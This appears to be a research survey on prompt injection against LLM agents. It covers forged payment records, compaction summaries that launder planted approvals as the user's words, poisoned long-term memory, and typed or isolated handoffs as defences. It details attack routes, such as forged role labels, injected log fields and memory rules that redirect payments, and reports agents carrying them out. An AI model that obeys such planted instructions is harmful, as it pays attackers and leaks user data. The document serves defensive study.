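For example, suppose notices come in only three formats. Genuine notices use them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and forged notices 40%, 35% and 25% of the time. The differences are 10, 5 and 5 percentage points, and the distance is half their sum of 20, or 0.1. A system that accepts only the first format accepts 50% of genuine notices and 40% of forged ones, a gap of 0.1, which is the largest any rule can achieve here.

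At a distance of 0.1, a system that accepts 90% of genuine records must accept at least 80% of forged ones. If the developer limits accepted forgeries to 5%, the system can accept at most 15% of genuine records. At a distance of zero, it accepts genuine and forged records at the same rate.

A text-only system's chance of allowing the payment depends only on the text it receives. The average of that chance is *p*_L over genuine texts and *p*_A over forged texts. Both averages use the same function, whose values lie between 0 and 1, so they can differ by at most the total variation distance. Pant and colleagues' formula for the best guesser's error rate expresses the same limit.

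Fei and colleagues also prove that some text-only system reaches the limit. It accepts a text exactly when the text is more likely to be genuine than forged. But building this system requires knowing the distributions of both genuine and forged texts, and the attacker chooses the latter. Price and colleagues developed methods for estimating the distance between two language models, but these require querying both models, and a defender can't query the attacker's.

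The theorem covers both commands and facts. The distance for commands is usually large, so good detection is possible but not guaranteed. GPT-4o-mini, for example, marked none of the commands in its banking summaries. For facts, the distance may be close to zero if the attacker copies the format and typical values of genuine records, but the theorem doesn't give the distance in any real case. If a careless forger uses an unusual layout or an implausible account number, a text-only system could do much better than chance. The theorem implies that no summarizer, prompt or detector can reliably catch careful forgeries while accepting the records they imitate.

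### Authenticating the source

The limit stops applying once the system has evidence from outside the text about its source. For example, a bank could digitally sign its statements, and ordinary software could check the signature. Labels that separate the user's messages from tool results are not enough, because a genuine email and a forged one arrive through the same email tool. Fei and colleagues propose a gate that gives Progent only authenticated text, mainly the user's own messages. This protects an account number the user has stated. They conclude that if the user relies on a document for the account number, the system can overcome the limit only by authenticating the document's source.

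In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) presents a design for agent memory in which software records each item's origin from the channel it arrived through, never from its contents. A summary of untrusted text therefore remains untrusted, however harmless it looks. Louck argues that checking content fails because an agent can paraphrase a planted instruction into a note that reads like its own.

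Louck's guarantees assume that the software has identified each channel correctly, and an attacker who takes over a supplier's real mailbox could pass a check of the sender. Partly for this reason, the design allows a payment to use an untrusted value only if two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user approves that specific payment. In the supplier example, the two sources might be the company's vendor records and a confirmation from the bank. The extra checks make the assistant less convenient, but suppliers change their bank details rarely enough that many businesses would accept the inconvenience.

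### Summaries that leave something out

An attacker can also benefit from a summary that contains no trace of the injection. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, the planted text sat in security logs, which record what visitors send to a company's servers. An attacker can choose the contents of many log fields by sending traffic to those servers. The logs still came from the company's own systems, so authenticating their source wouldn't have helped.

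The study's 96% failure rate came from one style of injection, which imitated the output of a trusted system, when GPT-4o-mini had only a basic prompt. The researchers tried each style on 120 synthetic attack logs. Direct commands to ignore earlier instructions succeeded 7% of the time, and false claims of authority succeeded 49% of the time. A fourth style, made to look like encoded text, never succeeded because the model didn't act on it. This result is a rough control. It suggests that GPT-4o-mini rarely left attacks out of its summaries when the planted text had no effect, so the injections probably caused most of the failures in the 96% case.

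The study doesn't give separate rates for summaries that left the attack out and those that only played it down. It reports zero explicit "benign" labels for the most successful style, but that count is doubtful because its one printed example of a successful attack describes the log as "classified as benign". The tests used one small, old model, so the 96% figure is weak evidence of how often current models would fail.

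Simple defences reduced the rate, which was 96% without them. Telling the model that the log fields were untrusted data lowered it to 75%, adding a filter for suspicious phrases lowered it to 27%, and restricting the output format lowered it to 38%.

Retention and marking can't describe this kind of failure, because the summary may contain nothing from the attacker. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that a summary can be accurate in everything it includes and still omit a crucial fact, which leaves a checker with no passage to inspect. Its method replaces one fact in the source document and measures how much the existing summary's likelihood under a model drops. The likelihood should fall if the summary covers that fact and change less if it doesn't.

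On 80 pairs of meeting summaries, the method ranked the summary with the omission as more suspect about 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. After a correction for changes in wording that preserved the meaning, this fell to between 59% and 62%. Much of the signal therefore came from the wording rather than the missing fact. Karkehabadi and colleagues did not test summaries that an attacker had manipulated. Their method also requires someone to choose the fact to check, which is difficult when the omission is an attack nobody has noticed.

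## What happens when a summary is read as the user's own words?

After compaction, an agent continues from a summary of its earlier work. The harness, the software that runs the model and its tools, has to give that summary a role in the conversation. None of the usual roles, such as user, assistant or tool, fits a summary that mixes the user's requests with the agent's actions and text it has read in files, emails and web pages.

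Harnesses tend to give the summary the user's role. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex (counting only sessions that Codex compacted locally), and the harness inserted the summary as a user message every time. The compaction code does the same in eight other harnesses, including Gemini CLI, OpenHands and LangChain.

The role assigned to a summary matters because other software uses roles to identify what the user wants. The permission system Progent, for example, writes its policy from the latest user message. Suppose a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March, and one of the transactions contains a request to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment because a question about spending doesn't call for one. The harness then compacts the session, and the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. When the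 user next asks the agent to continue, Progent reads the summary as the user's message and writes a policy that permits one transfer, to the attacker. Progent enforces that policy correctly, but the policy is based on a model's account of the conversation instead of the user's own request. This laundering can happen even when the summary is accurate.

### The same summary in two positions

To isolate the effect of position, Fei and colleagues took 15 pairings of a banking task with an injection and varied what Progent received as the user's message. The user's new message said only to continue from where they had left off.

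| What Progent read as the user's message | Policy gained permissions | Policy named the attacker's account |
|---|---|---|
| The new message alone | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The user's original request, restated | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The summary, with the planted text removed | 9 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| The full summary | 21 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| The new message, with the full summary placed in a tool result | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

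Every summary in the last row contained the attacker's account number, so a missing number can't explain the zero. In the third row, a summary in the user's position often widened the agent's permissions even without an injection. When there was an injection, the planted text determined who could benefit from the wider permissions.

The zero in the last row follows almost directly from Progent's design. Progent reads only the list of tools and the user's message when it writes a policy, so a summary in a tool result can't affect the policy. The result confirms that the problem comes from placing the summary in a user message, but it doesn't show that tool results are safe for a model that reads the whole conversation. Some evidence on that comes from a test of spotlighting, a defence that puts markers around tool output and tells the model to ignore instructions inside them. The agent made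 the attacker's transfer in 34 of 64 runs when the summary was a user message, and in 5 of 64 when the same summary was a marked tool result.

In a broader comparison, the attacker's action succeeded after compaction in 31 of 100 cases with Progent and 33 of 100 with no defence. A repeat of the Progent runs gave 26 successes. Progent had blocked these injections before compaction, so a single summary removed most or all of its benefit. GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries and acted as the agent in these tests. A stronger model would probably have followed fewer of the injections.

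Fei and colleagues wrote a new policy for each request, which let summaries influence the policy. Progent's own integrations avoid this by writing one policy at the start of a session. But in sessions with two tasks and no attack, the agent finished the second task only 7 times out of 60 with a fixed policy, compared with 41 out of 60 when each request had its own. A fixed policy is safe from summaries largely because it doesn't change with the user's later requests, and few users of a long-running agent would accept that.

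### When the user has already named the right account

In those tests, the policy had to come from a vague request to continue. Progent would presumably do better when the user has said exactly whom to pay. Fei and colleagues tested this with a user who gives the agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice comes from an attacker and lists a different account, but contains no instruction to the agent. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

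When Progent used GPT-4o to write policies from the summaries, 290 of 320 allowed a payment to the attacker's account, compared with 189 of 320 when it used GPT-5.5. Policies written from the user's messages never allowed that payment with either model, and those GPT-5.5 wrote always allowed the payment to the correct account. The summaries led to errors because they recorded the account from the notice beside the one from the user, and Progent treated both as coming from the user. The summarizers, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5, again handled commands better than data. When the notice contained a command, no policy written from a summary allowed the attacker's payment.

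Some agents then used the permission. GPT-5.4 mini paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs when it read the summary and worked under the policy written from it.

Moving the summary to a tool result would not have solved this, because the summary had replaced the user's earlier message. Progent would have received neither the landlord's account number nor the attacker's. When it had only the final request to pay the rent, it did not restrict the recipient in any session. A developer therefore has to give the permission system the user's actual words separately from the summary, which the agent still needs to keep track of its work.

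### Passing on only authenticated user turns

Fei and colleagues propose a gate that does this, while the agent continues to read the summary. Progent receives the user's messages word for word, along with text from any tools the developer has chosen to trust.

The gate relies on message authentication codes. A code of this kind is a short tag that software computes from a message and a secret key, and nobody without the key can produce a valid tag for a new message. When the *i*-th user message arrives, the harness computes

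*w*ᵢ = MAC(*K*₁; session, *i*, origin, text),

where *K*₁ is a key that the agent can't read. At compaction, trusted software copies every tagged message unchanged and computes one more tag for the whole list,

σ = MAC(*K*₂; session, *b*, *m*, list),

where *b* is the number of the compaction and *m* is the number of tagged messages so far. Before Progent writes a policy, the gate checks every tag, the order of the messages and the count. If any check fails, Progent gets an empty policy, which permits no tool calls.

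Each part blocks a different attack. The individual tags keep out forged messages. The tag on the list prevents an attacker from reordering genuine messages or replaying one, such as an old payment request. The count exposes a missing message, which matters if that message cancelled the payment. Without the count, the gate accepted a list with a missing message in all 76 transcripts tested.

If the keys and counters stay out of the attacker's reach and the harness correctly identifies what came from the user, Progent provably receives either the complete sequence of the user's messages or nothing, except with negligible probability. An attacker can still stop the agent from working by making a check fail, but can't influence the policy. In 608 trials of eight attacks on the gate, no message from the attacker reached Progent.

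The researchers then reran 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes.

| Policy written from | What the agent read | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary | Summary as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| The new message alone | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| Authenticated messages | Summary as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| Authenticated messages | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
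| Authenticated messages | The user's messages, no summary | 1 | 26 |
| The user's request, before compaction | The full conversation | 2 | 27 |

The one attack that succeeded with the gate also succeeded in the uncompacted session, so compaction did not cause it. As with Wang's 0 of 40, though, the true rate of successes caused by compaction could be as high as 9%. The gate's policies also allowed the attacker's call in 5 or 6 of the 40 episodes when the agent read a summary. In those episodes the user's own request had not specified the recipient, and the gate can't make a vague request more precise by preserving it.

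The table also shows that, surprisingly, the agent completed more tasks when it read only the user's messages (26) than when it read the summary as a tool result (19). These benchmark tasks are short, so the agent could redo the work from the original request. That would be much less practical after a day of coding, so the summary is probably more valuable in real sessions than these results suggest.

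The gate can also block legitimate payments when the user relies on a document. When the user asked the agent to pay the rent as the notice requested, policies written from the user's messages allowed payment to the notice's account in 0 of 80 cases with GPT-4o and 8 of 80 with GPT-5.5. This protects well against a forged notice, but it would block a genuine change of account just as often, because Progent has no access to the notice. The gate has also run only on replayed benchmark sessions, not in a working product. Its computation takes less than half a millisecond per request.

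### OpenAI's change to Codex

Codex's reviewer, Guardian, checks tool calls with side effects against what the user authorized. On 15 October 2026, OpenAI changed Guardian to attribute compaction summaries to the assistant instead of the user. Fei and colleagues compared a version from before the change with one from after it. They paused live sessions after the first compaction and added the attacker's tool call for Guardian to review.

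With ordinary summaries, the change made no measurable difference. Both versions approved 2 of 33 calls when the user had told the agent to follow a landlord's notice, and none of 18 otherwise. The researchers then edited the saved summary to say that the user had requested the attacker's payment. The old version approved 5 of 33 calls, and the new version approved none. These numbers are small, but they are what one would expect if Guardian already identified who had said what fairly well and the change removed a remaining way to mislead it.

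Fei and colleagues also wrote their own filter following OpenAI's approach. It passes on every user message except those the harness has marked as summaries. When everything stayed within one running program, the filter gave Progent the same text as the gate in all 40 episodes. It failed when messages passed through files the agent could edit, such as a saved session, because an attacker could replay genuine user messages from those files or splice them together. So a developer who keeps the user's messages where the agent can't write may not need the cryptography.

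Misattribution can also occur without an attacker. Fei and colleagues cite an August 2026 report from a Codex user in which a summary turned the assistant's plan into an authorization from the user. Like compaction, delegation in Claude Code can make an agent's words look like the user's, because the new agent receives the first agent's instructions in the user's role. If the first agent has read untrusted content, a permission system that reads only the latest user message could mistake those instructions for the user's own.

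### Losing track of the speaker before the summary is written

A summary can also be wrong about who said what. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi traced one cause to code that runs before the summarizer.

A harness stores each message's role in a separate field. Some harnesses keep those fields when they send the conversation to the summarizer, while others flatten it into one long string and mark each message's author with a text label. The flattening harnesses in the study did not escape copies of these labels (alter them to read as ordinary text) when they appeared inside a file or web page. An attacker's page could therefore contain a passage that looked like another message from the user. The summarizer could pass this on as the user's instruction without obeying it or making any mistake, because its prompt required it to record the user's instructions faithfully.

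Dabirsiaghi planted a false statement that the user had already approved a command. He ran it through the real flattening code and compaction prompts of nine harnesses, with three models and five runs per model. A language model judged whether each summary recorded the approval as the user's.

| Harness | How it passes the conversation on | Forged approvals attributed to the user |
|---|---|---|
| pi, opencode, Aider | Flattened text | 15 of 15 each |
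| OpenHands | Flattened text | 14 of 15 |
| Cline | Flattened text | 13 of 15 |
| Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | Separate messages with roles | 0 of 15 each |

Each harness had a failure rate of either 0% or at least 87%. With 15 runs per harness, one that had no failures could still have a true failure rate as high as 20%. The four harnesses that kept the roles had no failures in 60 combined runs, which puts the upper limit on their overall failure rate near 6%.

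Two further comparisons suggest that flattening was responsible. In a separate set of tests on pi, summaries attributed the planted statement to the user 87% of the time when it carried a forged label and 6% when the same words appeared without one. Changing the model made little difference to pi, with rates between 67% and 69% for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Zhipu. Adding a defence to the prompt had a smaller effect. When Dabirsiaghi applied Gemini CLI's rule against injections to flattened conversations, laundering fell from 53% to 46% with Anthropic's model, from 83% to 62% with OpenAI's and from 86% to 60% with Zhipu's.

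This failure is closer to SQL injection than most prompt injection is, because ordinary code erased a reliable boundary between the user's words and everyone else's. A programmer can restore the boundary by escaping the labels before flattening or by keeping each message's role in its own field. Dabirsiaghi did not test escaping directly, but he expects escaped text to behave like the unlabelled text, which would reduce laundering on pi to roughly 6%.

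### Acting on a forged approval

A false approval in the summary does harm only if the agent relies on it. Dabirsiaghi found that in simulated sessions of about 26,000 tokens, agents ran the command in 5 of 5 runs after a forged approval and 5 of 5 after a genuine one. In sessions of about 263,000 tokens, they ran it in 2 of 5 runs after either kind. They never ran it without an approval. Agents in the longer sessions were more cautious about the command whether the approval was forged or genuine, so the lower rate doesn't mean they had noticed the forgery.

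He also ran the complete attack in the real pi program, using a scripted user. In 3 of 6 attacked sessions, the agent refused to run a script from the attacker's guide, then ran it after compaction. This happened in none of 5 control sessions, where the guide was identical except for the forged line. In a sixth control session, the agent ran the script before compaction. If the forged line had no effect, all three cases would still have fallen in the attacked group about 12% of the time, so this result is weak on its own. It is more convincing alongside the summaries, which recorded an approval the user never gave. The rate varied with what the user typed after compaction.

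It mattered a lot whether the summary kept the agent's original refusal. In another experiment, the agent in each conversation had carefully inspected the script and explained why it was unsafe. The summaries usually kept these concerns, and the attacker's command ran in only 1 of 40 attacked runs, even though most summaries still contained the forged approval. This is a reason for developers to have agents write down their safety checks, but it is not a dependable defence because compaction may drop the explanation, as it did in some of the live sessions.

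Dabirsiaghi's other defence is a check on the finished summary. The harness still has the genuine user messages, so ordinary code can compare them with every statement attributed to the user in the summary. Requiring an exact match was useless. Good summaries paraphrase, so the check rejected 72% to 100% of legitimate statements. In the better version, if a statement resembles the untrusted text more closely than anything the user said, the code keeps the statement but removes the attribution.

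This check caught 77% of laundered statements and demoted 2% of legitimate ones, while a stricter setting caught 82% but demoted 9%. The legitimate statements came from only four clean sessions, so the false alarm rate could be quite different elsewhere. More importantly, nobody has tested the check against an attacker who knows how it works, and Dabirsiaghi expects that text written in the user's style would often evade it. The check makes sense as an extra precaution for a harness that has already fixed its flattening code, but it misses 23% of attacks that weren't adapted to evade it, which is far too many for a main defence.

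### Why the two studies can agree about Codex and Gemini CLI

Fei and colleagues list Codex and Gemini CLI among the harnesses that present summaries as the user's words, whereas Dabirsiaghi found that neither ever attributed the planted approval to the user. These results are compatible because Dabirsiaghi examined what goes into the summarizer and what it writes, while Fei and colleagues examined where the harness puts the finished summary.

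Suppose Codex summarizes a conversation about the landlord's notice. The summarizer's input shows that the notice came from a tool, and the summary says that the notice gives an account number for the rent. Dabirsiaghi would count this as correct, because the summary names the real source. Codex then inserts the whole summary as a user message. If a system like Progent processes that message, it may put the account into its policy, because the number appears in a message labeled as the user's.

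A forged approval is useful to an attacker only if the summary says that the user gave it, while an account number can be useful wherever it appears. When Fei and colleagues used Codex's compaction prompt with GPT-4o-mini, 10 of 40 banking summaries kept the attacker's account, and the policy included it in 6 of those cases. These figures aren't an attack rate for Codex, which uses Guardian instead of Progent. But they show that a prompt from a harness that Dabirsiaghi found safe can still produce summaries that mislead a permission system.

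A developer therefore has two separate problems to fix. Keeping roles intact in the summarizer's input helps it attribute statements correctly, and giving the summary a role other than the user's prevents software from reading it as the user's own words. Dabirsiaghi recommends both. Cline, Aider and OpenHands had both problems because they flattened the conversation and then inserted the summary as a user message.

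### When a summary becomes memory

Compaction affects the rest of one session, but many agents also store summaries for later sessions, when the original source may no longer be available. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, a 2025 article from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated the risk on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. When its memory feature is on, the service summarizes each session when it ends and can keep the summary for up to 365 days. It adds the summary to the system instructions of later sessions, the part of the prompt that normally holds the developer's rules. Models tend to give these instructions at least as much weight as the user's messages, so the planted text can end up more trusted than it would after compaction.

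The researchers built a travel assistant that could book trips and read websites. A user gave it a link from an attacker, and the assistant fetched the page. At the end of the session, the summarizer included the page's hidden instructions in the stored summary. When the user returned days later to book another trip, the assistant made the booking and also sent the details to the attacker's server. The user saw nothing unusual in either session.

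Amazon's default summary prompt instructed the model to summarize the user's goals and the assistant's actions, and never to forget any detail. The conversation included the full output of every tool, so text from a web page could enter the summary even though those two topics seem to exclude it. The attack worked with Amazon's unmodified prompts and its Nova Premier model.

The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but Unit 42 reports no success rate. The researchers also left Bedrock's optional protections off. They do not consider the attack a vulnerability in Bedrock, and Amazon told them that its Guardrails filter protects against it effectively. That may be true of this page, but the article describes no test with the filter on. Guardrails is designed to recognize malicious text, and Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attackers could usually get past such defences.

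### How often does stored memory hide its source?

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured what happens when models condense outside content into memory. For example, a web page might recommend a workflow, and the stored note might say the user follows it. They counted a note as laundered if it presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation. They then gave the notes to an agent working on a later task.

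On tasks adapted from AgentDojo, between 96% and 100% of notes were laundered, depending on the model, but the attack success rate could be much lower. With Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, 99.0% of the notes were laundered, while the agent took the unauthorized action in only 8.3% of cases. Measuring only the actions would have made this memory look fairly safe, even though the false notes would have remained in storage, where a more capable agent, or the same agent on a different task, might act on them.

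These rates probably overstate the problem in well-designed systems. The models that wrote the notes were small and old, and their prompt was for useful memories, with no request for sources. Zhan and colleagues got much better notes when they asked models to preserve the speaker. But better notes may not be enough, because an agent can read that a claim came from a web page and still act on it. Xu and colleagues tried prompts that recorded the source in the text, and with Qwen2.5-3B on synthetic tasks, the attack success rate was 97%, compared with 87% for ordinary notes.

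Their proposed firewall keeps the source in a separate field that the model can't edit, an approach close to Louck's. No claim in a note can have more authority than its least trusted source:

authority(claim) ≤ min authority(source),

where the minimum covers every source that supports the claim. The user can raise a claim's authority by confirming it for a specific action. The agent may use outside content when it looks something up, but purchases, changes to passwords and other actions with outside effects require a recorded confirmation.

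With correct records, the firewall blocked every unauthorized high-risk action in the tests and allowed nearly all the legitimate ones. But legitimate actions came with a recorded confirmation and attacks didn't, so this mostly shows that the software enforces its rule. The results with faulty records are more informative. When 20% of the source records were missing, no attack succeeded, but users were inconvenienced because only 81% of legitimate actions went through. When the researchers forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

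### Does condensing memory weaken an attack?

Summarizing seems to remove many planted instructions before they reach a later session. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of storing an agent's experience, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. The attack succeeded in about 77% of later rounds when the agent kept its raw history, about 12% when it stored written reflections, and between 3% and 15% when it stored condensed lessons.

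This fits Mahoney and colleagues' report that summarizing agents often dilute injections. The reduction is large, but stored memory gives an attack repeated chances. An instruction with a 12% chance of taking effect in each of 20 independent tasks would take effect at least once about 92% of the time. The true figure could be much lower, because an instruction either remains in memory or doesn't, so the chances aren't independent. Yang and colleagues' protocol also favoured the attacker. For agents that retrieve notes from a database, they ran 300 tasks designed to lead the agent to the malicious page before testing it on 20 unrelated ones.

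Those figures combine whether the instruction survives in memory with whether the agent later follows it. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. In one case, an imported note tells an agent to name a different company as the payee in future expense summaries. The researchers check whether the agent has saved the rule, delete the note, and then ask for an expense summary in a new session.

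The tests covered the agent systems Claude Code and OpenClaw, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Once a rule from outside content had entered memory, the agents followed it in 59% to 76% of later sessions. In 56% of cases on average, the agent followed the attacker's rule, completed the user's task and showed no sign of trouble, such as looping or contradicting itself. A user who checked only that the expense summary was complete would have missed the wrong payee.

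These percentages exclude every case in which the agent didn't save the rule, so they don't measure how often an attack would succeed from start to finish. In the first session, the agent was also asked to adopt a workflow convention, and was given a second chance if it had saved nothing. Like Leong's request to save company rules, this setup encourages the agent to treat the document as a source of rules. An agent that was only summarizing the note would have had less reason to remember it.

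A smaller experiment comes closer to measuring how often a full attack succeeds. Wang and colleagues showed Claude Code, running the recent Claude Haiku 5.5, a shopping page containing an instruction to favour a certain product in future. They showed it the page once and carried only its memory into later sessions. The agent favoured that product in 42.5% of later sessions when the instruction was ordinary text, and in 40% when it was inside an image. After a page with no injection, the figure was 2.5%. The experiment used controlled pages and a single agent, but the result suggests that the problem is not limited to old models.

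Saved rules could also remain effective across later sessions. In a separate test of Claude Code with GPT-5, the agent followed a saved rule in 70% of cases immediately and in 60% after four unrelated sessions. Inspecting the memory might miss some injections. In the shopping experiment, each type of injection led to six sessions in which the agent favoured the attacker's product even though the researchers' check had found no complete rule in its memory.

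## Do typed or short outputs keep instructions out?

An injected instruction can survive in a summary or a stored note because both can hold any sentence. A developer can prevent this by restricting what the quarantined agent can pass on to outputs that can't contain an instruction. If the privileged agent receives only "yes" or "no", even an attacker who completely controls the quarantined agent can send nothing else. This protection doesn't require any model to recognize an attack, which is its main advantage over prompts, warnings and detectors.

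### Counting the attacker's choices in bits

A handoff that allows *n* different messages carries at most log₂ *n* bits of information. In the supplier example, a yes-or-no answer to whether the supplier wants a new delivery date carries at most one bit. If the quarantined agent instead picks one of eight next steps the developer has listed, such as confirming the date or asking for clarification, it passes on at most three bits, because 2³ = 8.

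| Handoff | Possible messages | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of eight options | 8 | 3 |
| A score from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.5 |
| A day in the coming year | 365 | 8.5 |
| 100 characters of text, from 95 keyboard characters | 95¹⁰⁰ | 657 |

The planted request to forward last month's invoices needs a sentence with an address in it, which is too long to fit in one bit or even three. A three-bit output may let the attacker pick among eight options, but the developer wrote all of them.

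Either answer can still be wrong in the attacker's favour. If one of the eight next steps is to send the supplier copies of recent invoices, the attacker only needs to get that step chosen, which takes three bits. If the question is whether an invoice matches an order, one false "yes" could cost the company thousands of pounds. The number of bits shows how many options the attacker has, not how much damage each one can do. This is why one type of injection in *Poisoning the Watchtower* still succeeded 38% of the time when the summarizer could only fill in a template.

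Bits also add up across answers, so a developer has to limit the number of answers as well as the size of each one. Two hundred answers, each chosen from eight options, carry 600 bits, nearly as much as 100 characters of text. Accepting a value from a list of *n* options moves at most log₂ *n* bits of the attacker's choice across the boundary, but Garby and colleagues point out that this limit holds only if the program fixes the list in advance.

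*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) builds this reasoning into a system called FIDES, which ranks types by how much information they can carry. Suppose a user asks an assistant to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. An isolated model reads the emails and returns a boolean, which is all the planning agent sees. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the details, which go to the calendar tool by reference. A policy can permit this because the emails have influenced the plan by only one bit. The tests of FIDES left this feature out, so they give no attack success rate for it. An agent would need something like it when the right sequence of tool calls depends on untrusted data. The paper reports that this was true of 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, and about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks.

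### Four permitted types

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2026) built three agents on this principle in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. Their quarantined agent may pass on only four types of value: integers, floating-point numbers, booleans, and choices from a list. They allow the first three because none can hold the words of an instruction. Choices from a list can contain text, but the developer writes and vets every option beforehand. They exclude free text because it could contain an instruction.

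The quarantined agent can send several values together if each has a permitted type. Lists have a small maximum length so an attacker can't spread an encoded message over many entries. The quarantined agent can also store text under a reference that the privileged agent can't open. The privileged agent can send anything to the quarantined agent, because the quarantined agent takes no actions that an attacker could exploit.

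The argument for numbers is weaker than the argument for booleans and fixed choices, because an integer with no upper limit can encode any text. The privileged agent is protected because it has no reason to decode the number and obey the result. Relying on this is reasonable, but it is an assumption about the model's behaviour, which a developer can avoid by giving every number a range.

The researchers chose tasks in which the privileged agent must make decisions based on untrusted content, so references alone would not be enough.

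- **Shopping.** The agent buys a product that matches the user's request. The quarantined agent reads each review separately and gives it two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The privileged agent sees the median of each score and the number of reviews.
- **Scheduling.** The agent arranges a meeting by email. The quarantined agent turns the other person's messages into a list of one-hour slots, and passes the description of the meeting by reference.
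- **Fixing bugs.** The quarantined agent reads a bug report and returns a category of bug, the likely scale of the fix, and a list of suspicious places in the code, each with a file number, line numbers and a role. A planner that never sees the report writes three possible plans. A quarantined judge that has seen it picks one and returns only the plan's number. The privileged agent then writes the fix.

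| Task | Model | Completed, no defence | Completed, typed handoff | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, typed handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing bugs | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, so the tests mainly confirm that the researchers implemented it correctly. The zeros also depend on a narrow definition of prompt injection, which covers only inputs that change the agent's task. A malicious bug report that sends the agent to the wrong file doesn't count as an attack, although Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that it could do harm.

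Typed handoffs didn't reduce the agent's success rate in scheduling, where the information that matters is a list of times. They didn't reduce it in shopping either, but the undefended agent succeeded so rarely that this is weak evidence that two scores can replace a review. In bug fixing, typed handoffs reduced the agent's successes by about a third. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the importance of natural language in real bug reports, which makes sense, because a user's account of what goes wrong doesn't fit into a category and some line numbers. The researchers also needed a lot of trial and error to find fields that worked for this task, and a developer would probably have to repeat that work for each new kind of task.

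### When the answer is valid but false

Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, looked at what an attacker could achieve with false answers alone. Placeholders hide reviews, comments and other text from outsiders from their web agent. The agent can ask a quarantined model about one placeholder at a time, and the reply must be a boolean, a number, a date or a choice from a list. A list can have at most ten options, and the agent can query each placeholder at most five times per task. Five multiple-choice answers therefore reveal at most about 17 bits.

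In a small test with 12 attacker goals, injections succeeded 17% of the time against an undefended agent and never against the masked agent. Mislabelling one untrusted part of the page as trusted raised the masked agent's rate to 6%, so the protection depends on correct labels.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then played an attacker who could set every typed answer. Most of the attacks it found would only make the agent fail at its task, but two were security problems. In one, the user wanted to invite a colleague to a particular repository. The agent couldn't read the repository names, so it asked about each repository in turn and stopped at the first "yes". A false "yes" led it to invite the colleague to the attacker's repository. In the other, the agent gave the wrong person access to the user's project. Both attacks require the attacker to anticipate the user's task, but neither requires an instruction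 to survive the handoff.

Nikolić and colleagues suggest that the agent should check every candidate and treat more than one "yes" as a sign of tampering. This should work in the repository case, because the genuine project would also produce a "yes". They queried each review separately for a similar reason. A malicious review can falsify only its own score, so an attacker needs many reviews to change the overall result.

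Some ordinary requests can't be answered with a typed value. Of 41 kinds of task from the software platform GitLab, the agents declared four impossible, including finding the name of a project's main contributor. The researchers recovered these tasks by letting the quarantined model return text if the user approved it first. Security then depends on the user noticing anything malicious in the text. Occasional approval requests seem manageable, but a user who sees dozens a day will probably stop reading them.

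### Valid JSON can still carry a command

Developers often call an agent's output structured because it is in JSON, a format that stores values under named fields. A schema specifies the output's fields and their types. But one of JSON's types is the string, which can contain any sentence. A text field for the supplier's reasons could therefore hold the request for invoices, and the JSON would still be valid.

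*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a threat survey, lists attacks in which malicious instructions pass a framework's validation and then control what later agents do. In Paul and Nandy's tests, a sanitizer that checked every message against a schema didn't reduce the success of attacks carried in messages between agents.

A schema also does little to ensure that the contents are right. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) compared ordering agents with and without an enforced schema. With the schema, the rate of unsafe acceptances fell from 13.3% to 8.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.0% to 41.7% for Gemma 2 2B. For two larger models, the changes were small enough to be chance. The paper recommends having separate software check each transaction against the business's rules before it is carried out, even when the model's output fits the schema.

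### AgentSys and the value of isolation

*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that leaves string fields open and still stops most attacks. The main agent never reads the raw result of a tool call. A short-lived worker reads it and returns a few fields, and the system discards everything else the worker saw or wrote.

The main agent declares the fields it wants before the tool runs. It might ask for a list of colleagues with their names and email addresses. Because the agent commits to these fields beforehand, the tool's output cannot make it request more. The worker receives the output, the declared fields and a brief record of the tool calls so far, but not the user's request or the earlier conversation.

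Wen and colleagues call the returned values "schema-validated" in their abstract, but ordinary code checks only that the worker has returned a readable JSON object. It doesn't check the object against the declared fields, which they describe as a best-effort contract. A compromised worker could therefore add a field or put an instruction where a name should be.

Workers can call tools themselves, so AgentSys adds a validator and a sanitizer. The validator, also a language model, reviews any worker call that could have side effects. Its input includes the user's request and the record of calls, but no raw tool output. If it rejects the call, the sanitizer removes passages that look like instructions and the worker tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

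Wen and colleagues removed these components in turn and tested each version on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini.

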